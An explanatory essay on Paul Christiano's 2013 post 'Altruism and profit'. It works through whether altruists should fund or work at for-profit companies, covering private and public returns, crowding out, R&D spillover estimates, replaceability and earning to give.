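# Paul Christiano's "Altruism and profit" and the case for altruistic work in for-profit companies

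## What the post argues and which objection it answers

Paul Christiano's blog post *Altruism and profit* (2013) argues that people who want to do good should not rule out putting money or working time into activities that businesses already pursue for profit. Many people who think about charity assume that they should avoid such activities, because the market will provide anything profitable. Christiano thinks the arguments for that view are too weak to justify ruling these activities out.

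Christiano is an American computer scientist who works on AI alignment, which means trying to build AI systems that do what people want. He led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and now serves on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. His post is an early piece of writing from the effective altruism movement, which GiveWell's *Effective altruism* (2013) defines as people trying to do as much good as possible with each dollar and hour they have.

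The post is dated July 11, 2013, and appeared on *Rational Altruist*, a personal blog that Christiano subtitled "Adventures of a would-be do-gooder." Nearby posts discuss whether to give now or later, whether to try to change other people's moral values, and how machine intelligence might affect the distribution of wealth. Christiano later started a separate blog, The Sideways View, where he published *Moral public goods* in January 2020. Wiblin and Harris (2019) referred listeners to that blog for his writing on general topics in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, an episode of a podcast about high-impact careers. *EA reading list* (Ngo, 2020) includes posts from both blogs, among them "Altruism and profit."

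### The market objection

Christiano thought that supporting technological development might be an efficient way to improve the world, a view he had set out in *Contributing to tech progress* in May 2013. When he suggested this, people often asked why altruists would have much impact by working on technological development when markets already reward it.

People made this objection more strongly when Christiano raised what he calls more extreme cases, such as subsidizing a corporation's research and development or a technology startup. They told him that these are for-profit enterprises, and that if "it were worthwhile to spend any more money on R&D," the company would already be spending it. He had recently heard the same argument about work to improve governance broadly.

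Christiano treats these replies as one objection, but they contain two separate claims. Someone who asks why altruists would have much impact is claiming that the work will happen with or without them. Someone who says that the company would already have spent the money is claiming that whatever the company has left undone was not worth doing. A person can believe either claim without the other. A donor might think that a drug is enormously valuable and that its maker will finish it without help. Another donor might be sure that a company will never fund a line of research, and conclude from the company's refusal that the research is no good.

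Governance seems the hardest of Christiano's examples to fit to the objection. If a city runs its courts or water supply better, most of the gain goes to residents, and no company can charge them for it. Such work is likely to earn little relative to its value, so the fact that nobody has paid for it is weak evidence that it isn't worth paying for.

The objection still has some force, and Christiano says he sympathizes with the sentiment. Companies employ people to find profitable projects, and their investors compete with one another and know more about the business than an outside philanthropist does. An altruist who claims to have found a good project that all of them missed ought to be able to explain why they missed it. Effective altruism's own standard strengthens the objection. GiveWell describes the movement as insisting on the most good, not merely some good, and a field already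 full of profit-seekers looks like a poor place to find it. Katja Grace, who took up one part of the question in *Should altruists pay for profitable things*, reports hearing a similar argument that profitable activities will happen anyway, or at least that the easy opportunities will be gone.

In *Charity for Corporations*, an investor's blog post from April, Peter (2013) mentions a talk in which the economist Robin Hanson remarked that for-profit companies seem to receive too few charitable donations. Peter suspected that some of this charity already happens under other names. He pointed to backers on the crowdfunding sites Kickstarter and Indiegogo, venture capitalists who sometimes favor worthier companies, and perhaps employees who accept lower salaries for work that sounds good for the world. These are one blogger's impressions, without supporting figures, but they make helping a company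 for altruistic reasons look less eccentric than the post's title suggests.

### How far the thesis goes

Christiano makes the narrow claim that the arguments behind the objection "don't seem strong enough to carry the conclusion." He calls the matter an empirical question, says he is uncertain about it, and grants that there are many good arguments on both sides. He concludes that "at this point it seems very unwise to take profitable opportunities off the table."

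Christiano argues against dismissing an activity without further thought because it makes money. He does not tell altruists to prefer companies or claim that profitable work does more good on average, so someone could accept his argument and still give only to charities.

There is a reasonable defense of the shortcut. Altruists have little time to evaluate options, so a rule that excludes a large class of mostly poor ones could be worth keeping even if it sometimes excludes a good one. Whether this defense works depends on how many good options the rule excludes and how good they are, and finding out takes evidence about particular industries and projects. If the question is empirical, neither a general argument from the existence of markets nor a general rebuttal can settle it, so Christiano has good reason to be modest.

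After this opening, Christiano introduces the five points he considers strongest in favor of being open to profitable opportunities. He says some answer common counterarguments and others stand on their own. This account draws only on the opening. The reasoning that follows applies ordinary economics to the objection as he reports it, and is not a summary of his five points.

### Private, public and total return

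An example with invented numbers makes the objection easier to examine. A firm sells a household water filter for $20, less than any rival charges, and keeps $5 after costs. A typical buyer would have paid up to $50, because the filter saves fuel for boiling water and prevents days lost to illness, so the buyer gains $30. The neighbors also catch fewer infections, which is worth another $10 to them.

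The private return is the part of the benefit that goes to the activity's investors, here $5 a filter. The public return is the benefit or harm to everyone else, which the investors neither receive nor pay for. Here it is $40, made up of the buyer's $30 and the neighbors' $10, so the total return is $45. Grace divides returns along similar lines. Customers pay for the filter, but what they gain beyond the price is part of the public return because the firm doesn't receive it.

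Now suppose that water differs between districts, so the firm must spend $100,000 on research to adapt the filter to each new district. It is considering three districts.

| District | Filters it would sell | Private return | Public return | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | $300,000 | $2,400,000 | $2,700,000 |
| B | 24,000 | $120,000 | $960,000 | $1,080,000 |
| C | 12,000 | $60,000 | $480,000 | $540,000 |

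The firm does the research for A and B and stops. In C it would spend $100,000 to earn $60,000.

In economics, a marginal quantity concerns the next dollar or worker rather than the average of all so far. The firm's research has earned $420,000 on $200,000 spent, an average of $2.10 per dollar, but the marginal project, C, would bring in only 60 cents per dollar. Anyone deciding whether to add money needs the marginal figure, because a firm with a very good record may have no projects left that are worth a donor's money. Donors may also find an excellent project at a firm with a mediocre record, one that the firm cannot justify to its shareholders.

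Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a donor pays for the $100,000 of research in district B, where the firm was going to work anyway. The same 24,000 households get filters, and unless the firm does something useful with the money it has saved, the donor has just given $100,000 to its owners. If the donor instead covers the $40,000 shortfall in district C, the firm can go ahead without a loss, and 12,000 households get filters that they would not have had. The donor's $40,000 then produces $480,000 of public return, or $12 for each dollar.

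The claim about influence is therefore true of B but not of C. A donor may not be able to tell which district is which, however, because the firm knows its own plans and has a strong incentive to describe B as a project it could never afford alone.

The same arithmetic applies to people who give their labor. An engineer who accepts $40,000 less than the market salary, on condition that the firm adapts the filter for C, closes the gap just as the donor did. This raises the question of whether another engineer would have done the work, which Christiano had discussed in *Replaceability* (January 2013).

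In real markets, part of what someone's work or money seems to achieve would often have happened anyway. Christiano reasoned this way in the 2019 interview when discussing the sale of shares in companies that farm animals. He said that if demand, labor and capital for an industry each fell by 1%, output would fall by roughly 1%, and the credit would have to be divided among the three. The split depends on elasticities, which measure how strongly buyers and suppliers respond to a change in price. He thought each of the three contributed a nontrivial amount, but added that he had not done the analysis carefully. He was discussing the withdrawal of money from an industry that some people consider harmful, six years after "Altruism and profit," and was not defending the post. Still, if withdrawing capital shrinks an industry by some fraction of the amount withdrawn, adding capital should expand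 one by some fraction too. The size of the influence claimed in the post would then have to be estimated, somewhere between nothing and the full amount.

### From "no more profit" to "no more good"

The claim about worth fails for a different reason, as district C shows. The firm looked at C and declined. Someone who raises the market objection takes this as a sign that the research was not worthwhile. The firm's owners would have lost $40,000, but the research would have been very worthwhile for everyone taken together, because $100,000 of research would have yielded $540,000 of benefit. In the objection, "worthwhile" first means "profitable for the investors," which is the only sense in which a company's spending decisions are evidence, and later means "good for the world."

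Let *p* be the private return on the next dollar and *q* the public return on it. A firm that cares only about its owners keeps investing as long as *p* is at least 1, but the next dollar does more good than it costs as long as *p* + *q* is greater than 1. Such firms therefore pass up every project for which *p* is below 1 and *p* + *q* is above 1. District C is an example, with *p* at 0.60 and *q* at 4.80. Anyone who concludes that no more good can be done because the company has stopped investing is assuming that *q* is zero, or too small to make up the shortfall in *p*.

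That assumption is sometimes true. If the firm could charge each household the full $50 value of its filter and collect $10 from the neighbors as well, it would keep $45 on every filter and earn $540,000 in district C, so it would go there without charity. The better a company is at charging for the benefits it creates, the stronger the evidence its refusal to fund a project gives about the project's value to everyone.

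The objection that companies would already have spent the money also assumes that they can recognize a profitable project and pay for it. A young company may see that a district would be profitable but find no lender who agrees. A profitable project then goes unfunded, and an altruist who funded it might do good and get the money back. This is a weaker basis for action than the gap between private and total return, because it requires the altruist to judge the business better than professional lenders do. The gap in district C does not require this, since the firm, its lenders and the donor can agree on every figure in the table and still have good reasons to make different decisions.

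Profit is still not a sign that an activity is good, because the public return can be negative. If each used filter leached chemicals into a river and did $50 of damage to people downstream, the public return would fall from $40 a filter to minus $10, and the total return to minus $5. The firm would still earn $5 a filter and expand into A and B. A donor who paid the shortfall in C would spend $40,000 to do $120,000 of net harm to the public.

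A positive figure also doesn't settle where the donor's money should go. At $12 of public return for each dollar, the subsidy for C is a good use of $40,000, but a charity that produced $15 for each dollar would be a better one. A defender of the market objection can instead argue that altruists will usually find more good left undone where nobody is making money. That claim is more plausible than the one Christiano kept hearing, but it depends on how the size of *q* varies between profitable and unprofitable work, which someone has to measure.

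## How much value companies capture and what an altruist's dollar adds

Whether more good is left undone where nobody is making money depends on how private and public returns vary together. Katja Grace works through that relationship in a short piece, "Should altruists pay for profitable things," but examines only the claim that the easy opportunities in profitable areas will be gone. Christiano covers the wider subject at greater length.

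Grace imagines many activities, each with its own private, public and total return. Each further dollar put into an activity produces less value than the one before, both for investors and for everyone else. Investors start with the activity that pays them most. As they put money in, the return on the next dollar falls until a second activity looks just as attractive, then a third, and so on until there is nothing more they want to fund. At that point, the next dollar earns the same private return, called the market return, in every activity they have funded. The activities they haven't funded would pay less than that even on the first dollar.

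Investors don't base their decisions on total returns, so total returns don't converge the way investors' own returns do. If the market return is 8% a year, two activities might each pay investors 8% on the next dollar, while one has a total return of 9% and the other 90%. An altruist would much prefer the second, but needs some way to tell them apart.

### Two limiting cases

Grace first supposes that private value is always the same fraction of total value, say 10%. With a market return of 8%, the next dollar put into any activity that investors have funded then has a total return of 80% (8% divided by 0.10). An activity they have passed over must pay less than 8% privately, so its total return must be below 80%. If it would pay investors 5%, its total return is 50%. In this case the market objection is backwards, because the best places for an altruist's money are the ones where businesses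 have already invested.

Her other case assumes that public value has nothing to do with private value. If investors have funded an activity, an altruist can then infer only that its public return is lower than it used to be, because earlier money has used up some of the good it could do. Imagine two activities that each start with a public return of 60%. Investors fund one until its public return drops to 20%, and ignore the other because it would pay them only 2%. The next dollar has a total return of 28% in the first (20% public plus 8% private) and 62% in the second (60% plus 2%). Grace concludes that altruists without better information should stick to things that nobody has funded. Her conclusion also requires the public return to have fallen by more than the funded activity's advantage in private return, as it has here, by 40 percentage points against 6.

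Grace expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two and to depend on the activities being compared. Even so, the model implies that if an activity's total return is probably higher than its private return, and investors are still funding it, its total return is probably at least the market return. She thinks this compares well with many causes open to donors in which no business has ever looked for a profit.

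Knowledge about particular products can improve on the floor. Grace suggests, though she isn't sure, that self-driving cars might produce many times more value than their makers can collect, while sellers of nootropics, substances people take to sharpen their thinking, might keep a larger share of theirs. If so, an altruist might prefer the cars even if investors were already funding them and ignoring the nootropics.

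### When altruistic money pushes other money out

In practice, an altruist's dollar lowers the return available to the next investor, so some people who would have put money into the activity invest it elsewhere. Economists call this crowding out, and the discussion so far has not accounted for it.

Let *T* be the total return on the activity the altruist chooses, *T′* the total return on whatever the displaced investors fund instead, and *c* the fraction of the altruist's money that crowds out theirs. The net effect is

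(1 − *c*)*T* + *cT′*

Suppose an altruist invests $100,000 in an activity with a total return of 80%, and *c* is 75%. Other investors withdraw $75,000, so the activity grows by only $25,000, which produces $20,000 of benefit a year. The withdrawn $75,000 goes to an activity with a total return of 30% and produces another $22,500 a year. The total benefit is $42,500 a year, or 42.5% of the altruist's investment. The table varies these assumptions, and all its figures are illustrative.

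| Situation | *c* | *T* | *T′* | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is displaced | 0% | 80% | – | 80% |
| Most of the money displaces investors, who move to something less valuable | 75% | 80% | 30% | 42.5% |
| All of it does | 100% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Displaced investors move to something equally valuable | 75% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The activity does harm, and displaced investors move to something useful | 75% | −12% | 30% | 19.5% |
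| The activity does harm, and so does the alternative | 75% | −12% | −12% | −12% |

Grace's first limiting case corresponds to the fourth row. If companies always capture 10% of the value they create, investors who move from one activity to another with the same private return do just as much good there, so crowding out hardly matters. She notes a small loss, because slightly lower returns will lead people to spend a little more on themselves and invest a little less.

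In her second case, displaced investors move to other profitable activities, whose value to the public is a matter of luck. This counts further against profitable fields, since a displaced altruist would at least have looked for something else worth doing. It doesn't change her advice, because unfunded activities were already the better choice.

Between these extremes, total returns are usually higher than private ones but vary a good deal. Grace reasons that an altruist's investment then achieves roughly the average total return on profitable investments. As the third row shows, when the altruist's money displaces an equal amount, the 80% doesn't affect the result, which depends only on where the displaced investors put their money instead. She adds that altruists who know more than the market about social value might do better by concentrating on a small set of profitable and valuable activities,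 because anyone they displaced would often be another altruist, who would move to something else in the set.

The harmful activity in the last two rows earns investors 8% and does everyone else harm equal to 20% of the investment, for a total return of −12%. Grace's floor doesn't apply here, because it assumes that total returns are higher than private ones. The 19.5% in the fifth row is a weak case for investing in polluters, because the entire gain comes from assuming that the displaced investors will turn to something useful. People who were content to own one polluter may well buy another. And if the useful activity is short of money, the altruist could fund it directly.

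Green and Roth (2025), in *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital*, modeled what happens when investors compete to own socially valuable assets. They identified strategies that do more good and earn more than the most common kinds of social investing. Such competition is a reason to expect a high *c* in popular companies, because if several well-meaning funds want the same shares, the company will get its capital whichever fund buys them. Green and Roth also found that a firm can sometimes have more impact by raising its profitability than by directly raising its social value. One plausible reason is that profits attract ordinary investors, whose money lets the firm grow.

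### Grants and investments

The formula counts all benefits, including those to the firm's owners. If enriching shareholders matters little to an altruist, it makes a big difference whether the altruist's money is a grant or an investment.

In the earlier example, an activity has a total return of 80% a year, with 8% going to investors and 72% to everyone else. Ignoring crowding out, if an altruist gives the firm $100,000, the public gains $72,000 a year, while the owners gain $8,000 a year and keep whatever the $100,000 bought. If the altruist instead invests the $100,000 on market terms, the public gains the same amount, but the altruist receives the $8,000 a year, which they can give away, and still owns an asset that may be worth $100,000. Investing is clearly better than giving if the firm would use the money the same way in both cases.

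When an activity pays the market return, however, profit-seekers would often have funded it anyway. Activities that pay just below the market return avoid that problem. For example, profit-seekers would not fund the activity that pays investors 5% and has a total return of 50%, so an altruist who invests in it displaces nobody. By investing $100,000, the altruist gives up $3,000 a year compared with the market, and the public gains $45,000 a year, or $15 for each dollar of income forgone. The 50% total return is also higher than the 42.5% that remains from the activity with an 80% total return after crowding out.

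Grants make more sense when even a patient investor would lose money, as in the filter firm's district C, but the donor should make the grant conditional on the company doing the work.

### What companies capture

Grace picked 10% as an example. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, examines how the gain from new technology is split between profits and lower prices for customers. It estimates that innovators in American businesses outside farming kept about 2.2% of the gain between 1948 and 2001. That estimate counts only profits above the normal return on capital. The captured share as defined here also includes the normal return, so it would be higher.

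Estimates for research spending are less extreme. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2018), from a Washington think tank that studies innovation policy, reported research in which American society received four-fifths of the total returns to research and development (R&D). The ratio of society's returns to private returns rose from 3:1 in 1980 to 4:1 in 2015, which means the share captured by companies fell from about a quarter to a fifth. With a market return of 8%, a captured share of 20% would put the total return at 40%, half of what Grace's 10% gives.

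Jones and Summers (2022) estimated the total another way in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*. If the United States stopped all R&D for one year and then resumed the same projects, it would save about 2.7% of a year's output. In every later year it would be one year behind, and so about 1.8% poorer. At a discount rate of 5%, which makes a benefit next year worth about 5% less than the same benefit now, that permanent loss is equivalent to losing 36% of one year's output today. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives $13.30 of benefit for each dollar of R&D. This figure accounts for the cost of failed projects, because the calculation includes all research spending.

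It also treats all growth in income per person as a result of research, which is generous. When Jones and Summers assumed that research takes an average of 20 years to pay off, the benefit fell to $4.90. When they instead added the cost of the extra equipment and buildings that growth requires, it fell to $4. Including health gains or benefits in other countries can raise it above $20. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) gives a similar range of £5 to £20 per pound, but it reviews existing evidence, so it shouldn't count as a separate measurement.

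In health care, some of the value that companies fail to capture goes to people who never buy the product. Many people are glad when a sick stranger gets treatment, and Jena, Mechoulan and Philipson (2010) estimated how much this is worth in the United States. Their baseline estimate was about a quarter of consumer surplus, the gap between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. At that rate, the water filter, whose buyer gains $30, would be worth another $7.50 to people who like knowing that the household has clean water.

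Inventors can't charge for that satisfaction, and the three economists calculated that R&D spending could be as much as 60% too low as a result. According to their working paper, *Health Care, Technological Change, and Altruistic Consumption Externalities* (2010), the usual incentives for research don't address the problem because they are based only on what buyers and sellers gain. The calculations are illustrative and don't measure the share of the value that drug companies keep, but they suggest that estimates based on buyers and sellers alone leave out part of the public return.

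Government research offers a rough test of Grace's two cases. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) estimate that American public research outside defense returns 140% to 210% a year to society. They compare this with an estimate of 55% for private R&D by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. One explanation they give is that governments fund more basic research, which companies neglect because they can't keep enough of the benefit.

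If that is right, the share of value that companies capture varies widely, and businesses avoid some of the most valuable work. This supports the idea that altruists should look where nobody is making money. Fieldhouse and Mertens warn that their comparison is rough and that the estimates come from different methods. But 55% is a high return, so the comparison doesn't show that company research is a poor use of money.

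National figures leave out gains to foreigners, which most altruists would want to count. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, estimated that worldwide returns to American public research outside defense are roughly twice the domestic returns. The gains abroad were concentrated outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An altruist who thinks a dollar matters more to a poor person would value those gains even more.

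### From the average to the next dollar

These averages mix very good projects with poor ones, while a donor must judge a single project at the edge of what a company will fund. Some such projects have private returns that exceed their total returns. Suppose a drug company spends $1 million on a near-copy of a rival's pill and earns $1.5 million, of which $1.4 million would otherwise have been the rival's profit. Unless patients benefit from lower prices or a better drug, the world has spent $1 million to gain $100,000. Jones and Summers mention duplicated research and this kind of business stealing as reasons companies may sometimes invest too much in new ideas.

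Jones and Summers still expect the next dollar of research to do well because, they reason, most of the value of research lies in its spillovers, the benefits that go to people other than the innovator. If spillovers are a multiple of private returns, or are unrelated to them, a project that barely pays its investors can still have large spillovers. These two possibilities are close to Grace's two cases, but Jones and Summers conclude only that additional research is worth more to society than to the firm. They don't compare research with activities that nobody has funded.

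Using models of economic growth, they estimate that an additional dollar produces between $3.70 and $11.40 in benefits. For the lowest figure, they assume that doubling research effort would raise its output by only 17%. They also point out that people are bad at predicting which research will succeed. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' first scores for startups had almost no relation to how the startups later performed. If nobody can tell good projects from bad ones in advance, the next project should be about as good as the average. That should encourage donors who want to support research in general much more than donors who think they have found the best company.

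Christiano's "Contributing to tech progress," posted on *Rational Altruist* less than two months before "Altruism and profit," considers what additional money would do. In its opening lines, he admitted that he didn't "yet know much quantitative justification" for his optimism about technological progress and could easily be wrong. A machine-written abstract of the post lists several ways for a philanthropist to help, including starting or supporting technology companies, subsidizing corporate or academic research, and offering prizes. The abstract also mentions three complications, each of which fits into Grace's model.

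Research money bids up the price of what research needs, especially researchers. If a donor spends $1 million on battery research and the number of scientists stays the same, the money raises salaries and draws people away from other fields. The world gains better batteries but loses whatever those scientists would otherwise have discovered, much as it does when investors move their money. The loss is smaller if higher pay brings new people into science. Jones and Summers think there is plenty of room for that in the United States, where they say too few people are exposed to research careers but talent is not scarce.

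Researchers also tend to solve the most attractive problems first. If a donor pays for the easy ones, harder ones are left, and scientists who would have entered the field may choose a different one. Part of the donation's effect is therefore to speed up discoveries that would have been made anyway, though that can still be worth a lot if the discovery is a vaccine.

The third complication is that research can attract more research, by removing a bottleneck or by making a field more visible and prestigious. Altruistic money then attracts other money, and *c* becomes negative. If each altruistic dollar spent on an activity with an 80% total return attracts another 50 cents from one with a 30% total return, the dollar's net effect is 1.5 × 80% − 0.5 × 30%, or 105%.

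There is some evidence of this for small firms. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite Howell (2017), which compared firms that won research grants from the US Department of Energy with firms that narrowly missed out, and found that a grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital. They also cite Myers and Lanahan (2022), who used patents as a proxy for value and found that firms with these grants captured only 25% to 50% of the value of their research. A donor has less reason to expect such results from a large company with easy access to capital, which could take the grant and do only what it had already planned.

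## Whether to start a company, join one or work for a charity

Someone who works at a company can do good in three ways. The work may help make a product with a high public return, such as the water filter. The salary, or a founder's shares, can pay for donations. And the job may bring skills or influence that the worker can put to better use later. The best employer for one of these may not be the best for another. An engineer at the filter firm does most of her good through the product, while a trader at a bank may do nearly all of it by donating.

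### Would someone else have done the job?

Suppose a surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had turned down the job, the hospital would probably have hired another surgeon who would have saved many of the same patients, so her counterfactual impact is less than 100 lives. This problem, called replaceability, is the market objection applied to a person's work instead of a donor's money.

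In "Replaceability," written six months before "Altruism and profit," Christiano listed several ways to think about taking a job, each meant to be less naive than the one before. The crudest credits the worker with everything they do. Another assumes that someone else would have done the same work, so the job matters only because the worker can spend the salary differently. But an extra applicant pushes wages down a little, and employers respond by hiring a little more, so some additional work gets done. If workers move easily between industries, the increase will be small.

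Christiano then considered what happens to the people a newcomer displaces. Someone who loses job X to the newcomer takes job Y, and the person who would have had Y takes Z. The chain ends with one more worker in the economy, doing whatever employers were most willing to pay for next. By that reasoning, a worker's direct impact is the same whichever job they choose. But he added that other people also care about more than pay, so an altruist who picks jobs partly for the good they do slightly changes what the whole labor force is willing to work for, and therefore which jobs get done. He was unsure whether the later steps were reasonable and hoped that someone who knew more economics would look at them.

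80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives advice on doing good through one's career, commissioned an answer to part of the question. In 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), O'Keeffe-O'Donovan asked how many jobs come into being when one more person enters an occupation. In the textbook model the answer depends on how strongly workers and employers respond to wages. If *s* is the elasticity of labor supply and *d* the elasticity of demand, the number of extra jobs is

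*d* / (*s* + *d*)

The number of jobs each entrant adds is always between zero and one. If the two elasticities are equal, it is half a job. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan expects less than half in banking and consulting, where people can easily switch to other work. He expects between a half and one in charities, whose staff care about the work and won't leave over a small pay cut. He thinks an existing estimate of 0.6 for qualified British doctors looks reasonable. The figure is close to zero when the number of training places is fixed, as it is for would-be barristers in Britain, and close to one when an employer can't find enough suitable people.

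These are informed guesses, because economists have rarely measured the elasticities for a particular occupation. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan mentions two studies of how nurses respond to the wage at a single hospital. One put the elasticity of supply between 1.3 and 3.8, and the other put it at 0.1. If the hospital's demand had an elasticity of 1, an extra nurse would add 0.2 to 0.4 of a job according to the first study and 0.9 according to the second.

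Some employers say they hire everyone who is good enough. Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm, and concludes that someone who joins such a firm takes no one else's place. A commenter named Paul, evidently Christiano since he mentions his own replaceability post, doubted this. He argued that the firm must have set its standard somehow, and that it will raise the standard as more people enter finance and the easy profits disappear. On this view, hiring everyone above a threshold is how supply and demand work within a single firm. But he agreed with Kuhn that working in finance has a real effect on the industry, and that many uses of replaceability had made people's reasoning worse.

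Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, came to a similar view in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). People had been using the idea that someone else would fill the job to dismiss both the harm of working for a bad employer and the good of working for a good one. Todd objected that the argument shows only that a worker's true impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller, and half of a large benefit is still large. The employer might not find anyone else at the same salary. If it does, the runner-up may be much worse, since employers usually hire their best candidate. The runner-up can also do good somewhere else. As for harmful jobs, most moral theories that don't judge acts purely by their results forbid hurting someone even if another person would otherwise do it.

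Todd apologized for the simple version that 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented, which he feared had put people off working for valuable organizations, including his own. He advised asking the employer what it would do without you, or giving more weight to whether the organization does important work and whether you would be good at the job.

### A worked case

In an example with invented figures, an engineer can join a company that makes cheap medical devices or take a job at a bank that would let her give away $50,000 more a year. A typical engineer at the device company produces a public return of $400,000 a year, and she would produce $40,000 more than that. Anyone she displaces at either employer finds work with a public return of $50,000 a year. The bank's business neither benefits nor harms the public. Her arrival adds 0.3 of a job there, so she displaces 0.7 of a worker, and that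 displaced labor produces a public return of $35,000 a year elsewhere.

| Jobs she adds at the device company | Public return from joining it | Benefit per donated dollar at which the bank is equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90,000 | $1.10 |
| 0.5 | $265,000 | $4.60 |
| 1 | $440,000 | $8.10 |

In the middle row, she adds half an engineer ($200,000), frees half an engineer to work elsewhere ($25,000) and contributes her own edge ($40,000). If she can give to a charity that does $3 of good per dollar, the bank is better if she is fully replaceable at the device company but worse if she adds half a job. If the charity does $15 of good per dollar, the bank is better in every row. How replaceable she is matters most when the options are otherwise close.

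### Earning to give

The bank job is an example of earning to give, which means taking well-paid work to donate much of the income. Replaceability once seemed a strong argument for it, because whoever would otherwise have had the job would probably have donated little. Almost all of the donations are therefore additional, even if the banking would have been done anyway. 80,000 Hours still accepted this argument in 2015 but called it relatively weak. Todd thought it mattered more that some people are unusually good at making money, that donors can move their money to whatever cause is most pressing, and that high-earning careers often build useful skills and connections.

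Christiano (2013) was more skeptical in rough draft notes. Advocates of earning to give observed that a talented young person in finance or technology might earn $20 million over a career, enough to employ several researchers. Christiano asked why anyone equally talented would then work as a researcher for a fraction of the money. Either people overestimate what they could earn, or good researchers accept low pay because they love research, in which case more money won't easily attract others like them.

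He proposed a simpler test, which is to compare yourself with the next person who would do the work if the pay went up, and see whether you are relatively better at the work or at earning. Suppose a researcher produces $300,000 of value a year and could earn $150,000 elsewhere, all of which she would donate. The next candidate would produce $200,000 and would want $80,000. The researcher produces $2 of value for each dollar she could earn, and the candidate would produce $2.50 for each dollar of pay, so the researcher should leave and fund replacements. If the candidate wanted $120,000, he would produce only about $1.67 for each dollar of pay, and the researcher should stay.

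People who care about a project work harder on it in ways that employers can't monitor, and they gain more from what they learn. For these reasons, Christiano tentatively concluded that effective altruists undervalued direct work. He did not object to earning to give for people whose skills are useless to the cause, or who mind an 80-hour week less than others do. The same reasoning applies to companies as well as charities. An engineer who cares about clean water may be worth more to a water filter company than an equally skilled one who doesn't, and the company may not be able to buy that commitment with a higher salary.

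### A founder's risk

Starting a company usually carries more financial risk than joining one. For example, someone might have to choose between a job that would leave $1 million to give away and a company with a 10% chance of making $20 million and a 90% chance of making nothing. The company would make $2 million on average. A person who wanted the money for themselves might sensibly take the job, because the first million would change their life far more than the twentieth. But for a cause that already receives $500 million, an extra $20 million may do almost 20 times as much good as an extra $1 million, so an altruist should lean toward the company.

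If 100 such people start unrelated companies, they can expect to raise $200 million for the cause instead of $100 million, and there is only about a 2% chance that they will raise less than they would have from the jobs.

In *Risk-aversion and investment (for altruists)* (February 2013), Christiano explained why he had rejected the view that altruists should ignore risk in all their investments. When the stock market falls, other donors lose money too, so charities run short just when the altruist has less to give. Even one small donor among thousands faces this problem if they all own much the same shares. He still favored shares over safe bonds because the extra return looked unusually high for the risk.

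A startup is different because its success depends mostly on things that have little to do with the stock market. Ordinary founders can't buy insurance against failure, because a guaranteed income would give them less reason to run the company well. They must bear the risk themselves, so many people avoid starting companies. Christiano therefore expected altruists to find good opportunities that others had passed up.

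The argument is weaker if altruists all start the same kind of company. A hundred software startups that depend on the same investors could fail together in a bad year, and the 2% in the example would rise a lot. Startups also tend to suffer in a general slump, so their risk is always partly tied to the market's. Altruists who don't own a startup could compensate by keeping their savings in safer investments, which would protect the cause without discouraging the founders.

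People also disagree about how quickly extra money becomes less useful. Once a malaria program has covered the worst-hit districts, it must move to places where each net prevents fewer deaths. But donors can switch to another disease or cause when the first has enough money, which individuals can't do with their own needs. A large fortune is therefore more useful to an altruist than to a consumer, though a small cause with few projects might not be able to use it.

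Startups may reward risk less than Christiano assumed. A reader of his post, pcm, cited a book by Eric Falkenstein to argue that low-risk shares had outperformed high-risk ones and that private companies had done no better than public ones. If many people pursue unlikely wins for the thrill or the status, their competition will already have removed the extra return an altruist hoped to earn.

### Paying customers and the poorest

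In the figures so far, a dollar of benefit counts the same whoever receives it. But companies serve people who can pay, and the blogger Scott Alexander thinks charity usually does more good for this reason. In *Does Capitalism Beat Charity?*, he compares investing $1 million in the grocery delivery company Instacart with giving it to Dispensers for Safe Water. He estimates that the investment would give 2,000 people a good deal on grocery delivery, while the donation would give 50,000 people clean water for ten years and save about 1,500 lives.

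Both figures are rough. The second implies that the charity saves a life for under $700, which seems very cheap, but if that figure were ten times too optimistic, the donation would still save 150 lives. Alexander also thinks the donation is less replaceable, because somebody else would have founded a grocery delivery company, whereas the charity could use more money and might never get it from anyone else.

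An investor gets the money back, usually with a profit. Alexander thinks this changes the comparison by a factor of roughly two, while VelveteenAmbush, a reader whose reply appears in *Highlights From The Comments On Capitalism & Charity*, thinks it changes the comparison completely. At the 10.3% a year that large American companies have returned since 1957, $1 million becomes about $134 million in 50 years, not counting what the companies did for everyone else. Alexander answered that wealth is pointless until someone uses it, that a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and that the people saved by clean water will work and build wealth too. Neither had a model that could settle the disagreement. The choice between giving now and giving later is separate from the choice between companies and charities, since the investor could give the $134 million to a water charity.

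A critic called Erusian complained that Alexander had chosen the wrong kind of company. He argued for social enterprise on the grounds that people who want to do good have an irrational aversion to making money. He described a firm that sells meals cooked by refugees and helps them get established, and another that sells water purifiers in Africa and donates some to poorer villages. Their founders could probably earn more elsewhere, but the firms cover their costs, so they can grow without asking for donations every year. The realistic choice for many altruists is between pure charity and a company like Instacart, with some profit and a lot of public benefit.

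Replying to a related suggestion, Alexander returns to the market objection that if no ordinary company is meeting the need, the product may not be very useful, or the people who need it may not be able to afford it. In the first case the enterprise does little good, and in the second it will leave out many of the people it is meant to help. Someone who wants both money and impact might do better to pursue them separately, by earning money in one place and donating it to another.

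In Alexander's own example, investors may reject a Kenyan dam because it returns 5% when the next Instacart would return 6%, and an altruist should then prefer the dam. As with the activities just below the market return in Grace's model, the dam's customers can pay nearly enough to give investors that return. But Alexander worries that he couldn't tell such a dam from a badly planned one, and he would want an expert evaluator to pick it out.

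### Starting a company instead of a charity

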